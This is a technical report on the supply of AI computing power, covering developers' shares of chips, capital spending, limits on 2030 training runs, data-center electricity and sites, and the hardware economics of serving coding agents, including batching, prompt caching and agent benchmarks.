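Converting these figures into shares of the world total requires knowing how many of the 20 million chips were running. In May 2026, Epoch AI assumed that chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold, which means 16 million or 12 million were in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together then had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute. All five developers together had about 38% if 16 million chips were running and about half if 12 million were. The rest went to smaller AI companies, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image generation and other uses.

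Developers can also rent compute from one another, which relieves one company's shortage without adding to the world's supply. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

### When the largest developers run out of room

Through 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold. That is possible only as long as other users have a large share left to lose. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total:

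share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, but growth would have to slow before then, because Google will keep using some chips to run its search engine's AI. If all five developers grew this fast from a combined 38%, together they would reach 100% in less than three and a half years.

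Once the developers' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the whole industry would have to buy four times as much computing power each year as the year before. Better chips would provide part of that increase. In 2025, new installations grew 2.7-fold while the large cloud companies' capital spending grew about 70%, so a dollar bought roughly 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. At that rate of improvement, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. At Epoch AI's longer-run figure of about 30% more compute per dollar each year, spending would have to triple annually.

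Growth of 2.5-fold a year from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean $2.5 trillion in 2028 and more than $6 trillion in 2029. A trillion dollars is already almost 1% of the world's annual output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up the economy dramatically.

Spending is high but is growing far more slowly than that. In April 2026, Axios put the large cloud companies' AI investment for the year at nearly $700 billion, including leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems. By June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) was projecting that they would spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. First-quarter spending was $156.1 billion, within 1% of Epoch AI's forecast.

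Developers' own spending on compute has grown faster. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Cloud companies may struggle to keep increasing their spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five largest were on track to have capital spending exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further increases would then depend on borrowing, savings or new investors. Asian chip stocks fell sharply in October over rising interest rates, doubts about financing, and talk of slowing AI development.

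TSMC said that it had checked its customers' finances and electricity supply and seen no sign of weaker demand, and that it had sent a team to inspect American power and data-center projects. Its willingness to build is some evidence that demand will last, since it would be left with empty fabs if it were wrong, though it also wants to reassure investors.

There are also technical reasons to expect a slowdown. Chips have become faster partly by using less precise numbers, down from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little room to go lower. CNAS adds that memory density has barely improved in the past decade, so more memory now requires more fabs.

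A slowdown in spending would take years to fully affect the stock of chips. If spending stays flat after 2026 and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the stock would still grow from 53 million H100-equivalents to about 97 million in 2027 (1.8-fold) and 153 million in 2028 (1.6-fold), ignoring chips that wear out. Developers would have to adjust to much slower growth, but programmers would still have more capacity every year.

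### How much goes to serving customers

OpenAI's serving costs have grown faster than its research costs. The Longterm Wiki, summarising Epoch AI's analysis, puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $5 billion on R&D and $2 billion on serving. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute, split about evenly between the two. Spending on serving therefore roughly quadrupled in a year, while R&D spending rose by about 60%. If the split stays even, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on each in 2026.

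Anthropic spent about 40% of its 2025 compute budget on serving customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic each divided their chips in the same proportions as their spending, they served customers with about 1.35 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8% to 11% of the world's working AI compute. Microsoft and other cloud companies also run copies of these models for their own customers, which may have added up to five percentage points. Programmers shared this capacity with everyone else who used ChatGPT and Claude.

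If the two companies had moved all their research chips to serving customers, their serving capacity would have only slightly more than doubled. Over a few years, growth in the total supply of chips matters more to programmers than how each company divides its chips between research and customers.

### The forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, provided that someone was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It estimated each physical limit separately:

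| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time that signals take to travel between and within chips. Training processes one batch of text per step, and the next step can't start until the software has adjusted the parameters. Within a step, the calculation passes through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards, with chips exchanging results along the way. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't shorten these delays.

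A developer can train a model in fewer steps by using larger batches. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the extra text mostly leads to the same correction, so the model learns little more from each step.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter uses 816 trillion tokens. With batches of 100 million tokens, it takes about 8.2 million steps. To finish in nine months, the longest run Epoch AI considered, each step can take at most 2.9 seconds. A run ten times larger needs about 3.2 times as many tokens. With the same batch size, each step can take only 0.9 seconds, though the model has 3.2 times as many parameters and probably more layers. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the latency limit is 15 times larger than the run it forecast for 2030, so latency shouldn't constrain training before then. Faster connections, different network layouts or larger useful batches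 could raise the limit.

Events since 2024 have partly followed the forecast. Epoch AI assumed that the computing used in training runs would grow fourfold a year, and later estimated that it had grown fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029 if they grew fivefold a year, or in late 2029 if they grew fourfold. If they grew only 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of chip sales, they would reach it around the start of 2032.

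Companies rarely publish their training compute, so it isn't clear whether training runs have stayed on the trend. Fivefold growth implies a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, and no such run is publicly known. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, has enough hardware for one. Its chips are equivalent to about 700,000 H100s and, at 40% of their 8-bit peak speed, could do 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 130 days.

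A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 22 million H100-equivalents for the same 130 days, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Even if spending stayed flat after 2026, the world would have about 226 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. The run would use about a tenth of them, which may be a reasonable share. The supply of chips doesn't rule out the forecast, but one company would have to control all the chips for the run and probably link several sites.

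Epoch AI expected electricity to become the tightest limit first, followed by chips. Consistent with that forecast, CNAS describes power as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chips had overtaken it by 2026. The two shortages affect each other. A company that expects to lack electricity orders fewer chips, so chipmakers see less demand and build fewer fabs, and chips are scarce when the power arrives. A developer may also delay training by choice. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

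## Electricity and sites for data centers

A chip is useful only once it is installed in a building with enough electricity to run and cool it. Power at this scale is measured in megawatts (MW), each a million watts, and gigawatts (GW), each a thousand megawatts.

### From one chip to a whole site

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, which shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Its first cluster started up around October 2025 with about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's stock-market filing lists the cluster's "compute power" as about 210 MW, which probably means the power of its servers.

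Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 server needs 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and networking. Other IT equipment, including the switches between servers, multiplies that by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply the result by about 1.4 at peak load.

| What the figure includes | Watts per chip | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
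| AI chips only | 1,250 | 137 MW |
| Complete servers | 1,910 | 210 MW |
| All IT equipment | 2,180 | 239 MW |
| Whole facility, with cooling | 3,050 | 335 MW |

The chips account for only about 40% of the total. Rankings of data centers usually use IT power, which leaves out cooling.

A data center rarely draws its full capacity, because some machines are idle or under repair. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, or 200 to 270 MW for this cluster. At 70%, the cluster uses about 2 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 2 billion kilowatt-hours, a year, which is what 190,000 average American households use.

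Training keeps servers busier than answering users does, because users' demand rises and falls and companies need enough servers for the busy hours. In the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that in 2030 AI servers will work at 80% of their maximum in training but only 20% when answering users. In a scenario where they raised the 20% to 30% and also assumed that idle servers draw more power, US data centers used about 20% more electricity, with no additional servers or grid connections.

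### How much power AI uses

The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power and could draw 20.4 GW in total, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of the world's AI compute. If the share is still similar, and other sites need about as much power for the same computing, AI data centers worldwide could draw around 46 GW. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW.

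Data centers' power requirements have roughly doubled every year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). Electricity consumption has grown more slowly. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency, found that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while use by all data centers rose 17%, to 485 TWh. It also found that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, which is at least a doubling each year. Part of the difference may arise because a site that opens in December adds its full capacity to the year's total but hardly any consumption.

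Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to use about 950 TWh, with AI-focused ones using three times as much as in 2025. Smith and colleagues expect 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) in the United States alone, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, up from 4.7% in 2024. They start from expected shipments of equipment and assume that enough power will be available, while the IEA expects shortages to limit growth.

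Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, but that would be a marked slowdown. If the United States has 72% of the 46 GW, or about 33 GW, its capacity would need to grow only about 32% a year to reach 100 GW by then. If it doubled every year, it would reach 100 GW in the middle of 2028.

### Power for the largest training run

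*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the American electricity research institute EPRI, forecasts that the largest single training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. The power needed to train a frontier model had been more than doubling each year.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would need 22 million H100-equivalents for 130 days. At Colossus 2's current efficiency, they would draw about 26 GW, including cooling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. Four years of such gains would reduce the power needed to about 7 GW, and spreading the run over nine months would reduce it further, to about 3 GW.

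No site now under construction is likely to reach 4 GW by 2028. The biggest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is planned to have 2.26 GW of IT power in 2028, or roughly 3 GW including cooling. The largest power plant in the United States can generate only about 7 GW.

A developer that cannot get enough power at one site can train a model at several sites at once. Each site holds a copy of the model and works on its own part of a batch of text. At the end of each step, the sites exchange the corrections they have calculated, average them and adjust every copy in the same way. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 830 MW, less than Colossus 2 can already draw.

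The distance between sites matters little, since a signal crosses 4,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 20 milliseconds and a training step in such a run could last almost three seconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP trains about 41 trillion parameters. At two bytes per correction, each site must share about 82 terabytes after every step, or about 28 terabytes a second. Developers would have to use very fast links, compress the corrections, or exchange them less often. Epoch AI therefore expects them to build sites of several gigawatts before they try to split a run across distant sites.

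Serving users is much easier to spread across sites than training, because one programmer's request doesn't depend on another's. A company can put copies of a model at many sites and send each request to whichever has spare capacity. An extra delay of 20 milliseconds hardly matters to someone waiting many seconds for an agent. Sites far too small for a frontier training run can therefore serve programmers, and if one loses power, the company can send its requests elsewhere.

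### What delays a site

Companies now take some of the largest AI data centers from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Power equipment often takes longer to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's newsletter summary of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report, lists waits of two to three years for transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to one that a site can use, and five years for gas turbines.

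Connecting to the grid can also require new power lines and substations, and the grid operator has to check that existing customers will still have enough electricity. In 2025, the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-center capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

Many American developers plan to build their own gas-fired power plants. xAI, now SpaceXAI, did this in Memphis and brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own turbines needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The 335 MW first cluster of Colossus 2 would therefore need about 435 to 570 MW of turbines. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, so the agency doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than waiting for the grid. Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power, but currentclimatedp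 reports that only 5.6 GW is under construction.

Power plants also need permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over nearly 30 gas turbines it was running without permits near Memphis, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already found that xAI was breaking federal law. Some of Colossus 2's turbines are across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have expected faster approval there. SpaceX warned investors that court orders or revoked permits could harm its AI business.

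Local opposition has become another obstacle. The IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data centers as concerns about electricity prices and the environment grow. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them.

Good evidence from Memphis supports the environmental concern. Researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near Colossus 1 after xAI installed turbines. The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a finding that prices in states with many data centers often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers.

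A developer that loses a vote can try another town, so the ballot results may not reduce total capacity. But they make it riskier to spend years preparing one site, and a town that refuses may be the one with a good grid connection.

### Will power run short before chips?

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that electricity would be the tightest limit on training runs in 2030. By December 2025, an Epoch AI newsletter was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The main reason for optimism is that electricity costs little compared with the hardware. Colossus 2's first cluster cost about $9.1 billion, or $1.8 billion a year if it lasts five years. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost around $0.3 billion a year. Doubling that price would raise the combined cost by only about 14%. SpaceX plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, while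 Epoch AI puts the cost of the completed Colossus 2 at $58 billion.

Data centers could also use the existing grid better. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, by partly shutting down at those peaks. A training run can pause, but programmers would notice if their agents slowed down on a hot working afternoon, unless the company could move their requests to another region. Ostrovsky also points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

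Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half the capacity of their grid connections, partly because they keep so much in reserve. At that rate, data centers would need 148 GW of connections in 2030. If they could use 60% of the capacity, they would need about 124 GW.

A rich developer can pay for an earlier place in the queue for turbines, but someone else then waits longer. Solar panels are an alternative, though current batteries run down after a few hours.

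The best test so far is how fast the largest sites have grown. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. These are some of the record holders, with the latest estimate added:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
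| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The pace has held since June. The record for IT power doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

If a lack of power had been stopping the leading developers, this growth should have slowed. But a record shows only what the most successful builder achieved, and SpaceXAI relied partly on its own turbines. Other projects may have waited years for power without affecting the table.

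In June, Epoch AI projected how large particular data centers would become. Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene have all roughly reached the sizes it expected by now. But it projected that Meta Prometheus would have a million H100-equivalents by October, and its latest estimate is 770,000. The difference could be due to a delay or a revised estimate, and nothing connects it to power in particular.

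Growth may slow. The largest site in the June projections was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. The seven-month trend would require more than 5 million by then. Epoch AI includes only sites where construction has started, so a larger site is possible, but little time remains to build it.

Power could also become the tighter limit again if chip production speeds up. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold in 2027, buyers will add about 84 million H100-equivalents. Even if these are 40% more efficient than Colossus 2's chips, they will need about 70 GW, around 50 GW of it in the United States. Smith and colleagues expect American data centers to add an average of 17 GW of grid connections a year. The memory shortage makes such fast growth in chips doubtful, and which limit is tighter could easily change again before 2030. The record so far is consistent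 with limits on electricity delaying many projects and making them more polluting and expensive, without slowing the largest developers much.

### Outside the United States

Data centers are putting unusual pressure on the American grid. They accounted for about half the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. In the European Union, total electricity demand rose by only 1%, and data centers were one of several causes. Some of the largest planned sites are outside the United States. Epoch AI projected in June that OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates would have the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips by the start of 2028, more than any site has today.

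China has abundant electricity but lacks good chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and 170 MW of IT power. Its estimates for Colossus 2 at the time were 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 MW. Horinger therefore had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but 18% of its power, so Huawei's chips there need about two and a half times as much electricity as those in Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing.

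More electricity can make up for inefficient chips only if there are enough chips. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes a much larger site. If 1 GW is its IT power and Z.ai has enough chips to fill it, the site could run the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s at Horinger's efficiency. But SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is already running its most advanced production lines at over 93% of capacity, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can assemble.

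## How a data center serves a coding agent

The number of tokens a data center can generate depends on how fast its chips can do arithmetic and fetch data from memory, how long the requests are, and how much earlier work the server can reuse.

A coding agent repairing a login page might start with a request of 8,000 tokens, containing general instructions, a list of tools, the programmer's message and a couple of files. The model outputs a short command, such as one to open another file. The agent's software runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. Each request has to contain the whole history because the model retains no information between requests. By the end of the job, the prompt may be longer than 100,000 tokens.

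### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

For each request, the server first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer, a stage called decode.

In prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens together. In every layer, the model calculates a key and a value for each token. Roughly, the key describes what the token is relevant to, and the value is the information it can contribute. Attention compares the current token with the keys of all earlier tokens and adds up their values, giving the best matches the most weight. For example, when the model reaches "count" in the last line of a function, the best match may be in the line that defined it.

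These keys and values don't change as the text gets longer, so the server keeps them in a key-value cache in high-bandwidth memory. Without it, the server would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, because a chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. Memory traffic usually limits the speed of decode. Each token depends on the one before, so the model writes them one at a time, and the chips have to fetch the parameters and the cache again for each one.

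Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72. Epoch AI gives each rack a peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 4-bit arithmetic and a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. Suppose one rack runs Kimi K2.6 for a single user with an 8,000-token prompt. To write one token, the rack must fetch 32 billion active parameters from memory at half a byte each, which takes about 0.028 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.0003 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99% of the time.

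Caches take up a lot of memory too. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35,000 bytes per token, or 281 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. Full keys and values for its 64 attention heads in each of 61 layers would take about a megabyte per token, but the model stores a compressed version about 28 times smaller. Compression makes attention require three to four times as much arithmetic during decode, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

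### Batching, overlap and drafting

Servers avoid most of this idleness by writing for many users at once, which is called batching. The chips fetch the parameters once per step and use them for everyone in the batch, but each user's cache is different and needs its own fetch:

time per step = (size of parameters + users × size of one cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

A large batch uses nearly all of the model's experts, so the rack has to fetch all trillion parameters, or 500 gigabytes, at each step, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each user with an 8,000-token prompt adds about 0.0005 milliseconds to the step. Under ideal conditions, a rack could generate a total of 109,000 tokens per second for 100 users or 720,000 for 1,000 users. Serving ten times as many users therefore increases total output 6.6 times but slows each user's answer by about a third.

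Memory also limits batch size. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes, and the parameters leave 12.9 for caches. That is enough for about 40,000 conversations if each is 9,000 tokens long, but only about 2,800 if each is 129,000 tokens long.

Prefill leaves memory bandwidth unused and decode leaves arithmetic unused, so a server can do both at once. It cuts a new prompt into chunks and processes one chunk in each step while it writes for other users, a technique called chunked prefill. If the overlap is perfect, the total time is whichever of these is longer:

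total time = max(all arithmetic time, all memory time)

Another way is to run the two stages on different machines and send each finished cache from the first to the second. Companies could then use chips with fast arithmetic for reading and chips with fast memory for writing. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues for mixing hardware this way because agents' needs for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity vary so much.

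Servers can also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single step. If the small model drafts "return total / length" and the large model would have produced "return total / count", the server keeps the first three tokens and corrects the fourth, producing four tokens for one fetch of the large model's parameters. According to Epoch AI, good drafting triples decode speed for a given batch size. Because it doesn't speed up prefill, the total gain is about 1.6- to 2-fold. Drafting no longer increases total output once arithmetic is the limit.

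### What the world's Blackwell chips could write

In May 2026, Epoch AI used these principles to estimate how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. Both belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed Hopper, which includes the H100. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s, enough for 27,000 racks, and about 1.5 million GB300s, enough for 21,000.

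Epoch AI assumed that every rack ran Kimi K2.6, that every answer was 1,000 tokens long, and that each user got at least 35 tokens per second, about the speed of the slower commercial services. It chose three prompt lengths: 8,000 tokens for general use, 25,000 for a typical coding agent and 128,000 for a long coding session.

The arithmetic for a request has two parts. Each token takes 2 × 32 billion FLOP for the parameters, in 4-bit arithmetic. Attention adds more, in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed on a GB200:

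attention FLOP per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × earlier tokens × heads × layers

While the model reads a prompt, keys and values have 128 numbers each. While it writes, it works directly with the compressed version, which has 512. A token in the prompt has, on average, half the prompt before it. At the chips' peak speeds, each request then takes up this much of a GB200 rack's time:

| Milliseconds per request | 8,000-token prompt | 25,000-token prompt | 128,000-token prompt |
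|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic to read the prompt | 0.89 | 3.96 | 56.9 |
| Arithmetic to write the answer | 0.28 | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| Fetching the user's cache 1,000 times | 0.52 | 1.56 | 7.8 |

Fetching the parameters 1,000 times takes another 868 milliseconds, which all the users in a batch share. (Epoch AI's article puts the 0.28 at 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. Its formula supports the lower figure.)

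Real servers are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, and found that the predictions were five times too high on average, though they were closer for the runs with the highest output. It got a good fit by assuming that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and that every step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to one another.

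With an 8,000-token prompt, the corrected calculation for one rack goes like this:

1. At 35 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 28.6 seconds.
2. The fixed delays take 5 seconds of that, and fetching the parameters takes 2.9 seconds at 30% of peak bandwidth. This leaves 20.7 seconds for fetching caches.
3. Each user's cache takes 1.73 milliseconds at that bandwidth, so the rack can serve about 12,000 users at once.
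4. The arithmetic would allow about 16,000 users, so memory traffic is the limit. The rack writes 12,000 × 35, or about 420,000 tokens per second.

With a 128,000-token prompt, arithmetic is the limit instead. Each request takes 59.8 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed, or 92 at 65% of it, so the rack can serve only about 310 users. The same steps for both kinds of rack give totals close to the ones Epoch AI published:

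| Prompt length | Users per GB200 rack | Tokens per second per GB200 rack | All racks, from these steps | All racks, as Epoch AI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 12,000 | 420,000 | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 4,000 | 140,000 | 6.7 billion | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 310 | 11,000 | 540 million | 500 million |

The close match is partly luck, because two simplifications roughly cancel out. These steps leave out drafting, which could raise the first total to about 30 billion. They also assume that reading and writing overlap perfectly, whereas Epoch AI's full calculation allows less overlap for attention. The corrections are also uncertain, because the fastest test runs used systems much smaller than a full rack.

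The rack produces fewer tokens in total when each user needs them faster. If users with 8,000-token prompts each wanted 60 tokens per second instead of 35, the rack's total output would fall from 420,000 tokens per second to about 305,000. At 100 tokens per second per user, the total would be about 120,000, because the delays and the parameters would take up most of the time in each step. Without drafting, no user could get more than about 127 tokens per second.

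### Why long prompts cost so much

Lengthening the prompt 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, reduces the output 40-fold. The arithmetic for the parameters grows 16-fold, in proportion to the prompt. The arithmetic for attention grows 256-fold, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each is compared with 16 times as many others. Attention's share of the arithmetic for reading the prompt rises from a fifth to four-fifths.

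The 40-fold difference also depends on counting only the tokens the model writes. With the longest prompts, the server reads 128 tokens for every one it writes, compared with eight with the shortest. If tokens read and written are both counted, the racks would process about 180 billion tokens per second with the shortest prompts and 65 billion with the longest, a difference of less than threefold. A supply estimate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt length and whether the estimate includes prompt tokens.

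At 35 tokens per second each, 500 million tokens per second is enough for about 14 million agents writing at the same moment. Several assumptions make this too high or too low:

- The estimate covers only chips with about 40% of the world's AI compute. If the rest were equally good at this work, the totals would be 2.5 times higher, but many of those chips are older and have less memory.
- It assumes that every chip sold is already running and spends all its time serving users, which makes it too high.
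- The strongest models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, puts Claude Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.
- It treats every request as new, so the server reads all 128,000 tokens from the beginning. For coding agents this is the least realistic assumption, since each prompt mostly repeats the last one.

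### Reusing cached prompts

When the agent sends its second request, the server has already processed nearly all of the text in it. If the server kept the cache from the first request, it only has to process the new part, such as the file the agent just opened. This is called prompt caching, and the share of the prompt already in the cache is the hit rate.

Reuse considerably raises the estimated capacity for long prompts. With a hit rate of 95%, the server processes only 6,400 new tokens of a 128,000-token prompt. It must still compute attention between these tokens and all the earlier text, but the arithmetic for the whole request falls from 60 milliseconds to about 8. Memory traffic then becomes the limit, and under the same assumptions the Blackwell racks could generate about 1.3 billion tokens per second instead of 500 million. Perfect drafting could raise this to about 4 billion, where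 arithmetic would again be the limit.

Hit rates that high are realistic. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test that SemiAnalysis built from 393 recorded sessions of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The test replays each session's requests in order, with the original text replaced to protect privacy. In the runs with DeepSeek's V4 models, half the prompts were longer than 88,000 tokens and a tenth were longer than 272,000, while the median answer was only 413 tokens.

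The main difficulty is finding room for the caches. An agent may wait several minutes for tests to finish, and its cache takes up memory the whole time. A server with B300 chips ran 384 sessions at once and held about 43 million tokens of cache in high-bandwidth memory, where it found 91% of prompt tokens. A server with B200 chips, which have less memory, ran 196 sessions and held 22 million tokens, and it found 73% of prompt tokens in high-bandwidth memory.

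The B200 server made up most of the difference by copying caches to the ordinary memory that its main processors use. It found almost another 20% of the tokens there. Ordinary memory is slower, but fetching a cache from it is usually much better than reading the text again. In one test with DeepSeek V4, using ordinary memory this way increased output by 82%.

If the cache hit rate falls from 95% to 90%, the server has twice as many tokens to read. To use the cache, a request has to reach the chips that hold it. In a test of the MiniMax M3 model on GB200 chips, the cache was split into four separate parts, and sessions often went to the wrong one, so the hit rate was 29% when 96% was possible. If a company moves an agent to another data center during a power shortage, the new data center has to read the agent's entire history again unless the company also sends the cache.

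Mistakes in handling caches can also make answers worse without slowing them down, so a test that measures only speed would miss them. In one test with a 127,500-token prompt, a model found only 2 of 128 facts planted in the text because the software had put parts of the cache in the wrong places. After a fix, it found all 128.

### Measuring agents instead of tokens

Until 2026, most hardware tests sent separate requests of a fixed length, which makes them poor guides to how many agents a data center can serve. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, introduced a test that replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in public code (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The sessions have up to 200 turns, and prompts range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000.

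The test adds agents until the system can no longer meet a required level of service. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro there are three levels:

| Level | Minimum speed for three-quarters of requests | Longest wait for the first token in 95% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

Artificial Analysis divides the largest number of agents by the power the chips draw to get agents per megawatt. This measure is useful when electricity is scarce, but it counts only the power used by the chips and their memory. At Colossus 2, the whole facility needs about 2.4 times as much power as its AI chips. A data center with that ratio would serve well under half as many agents per megawatt of total power.

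In the first results, Blackwell systems served far more agents per megawatt than Hopper systems, and full racks did better than single servers. Part of the lead over Hopper may come from tuning, because Nvidia supplied the settings for its newest chips, while Artificial Analysis prepared those for the older H200 and AMD's MI355X. Artificial Analysis expects all the results to improve as software does.

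Some newer results count total tokens instead of agents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* includes cached prompt tokens in its total, although the server does barely any work on them. With prompts and answers like those in AgentX, more than 99% of the total would be prompt tokens. The total can be hundreds of times higher than the number of tokens written, so it can't be compared with Epoch AI's estimate.

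The two benchmarks also represent a typical coding agent differently. AgentX's median prompt is more than three times as long as AgentPerf's average, and its maximum, about a million tokens, is also much higher. AgentPerf's agents each worked on one problem in a public project, while AgentX's sessions came from employees of a single firm who use Claude Code heavily. Neither sample shows what the average programmer does, but the difference between them is large enough to change a supply estimate several-fold.

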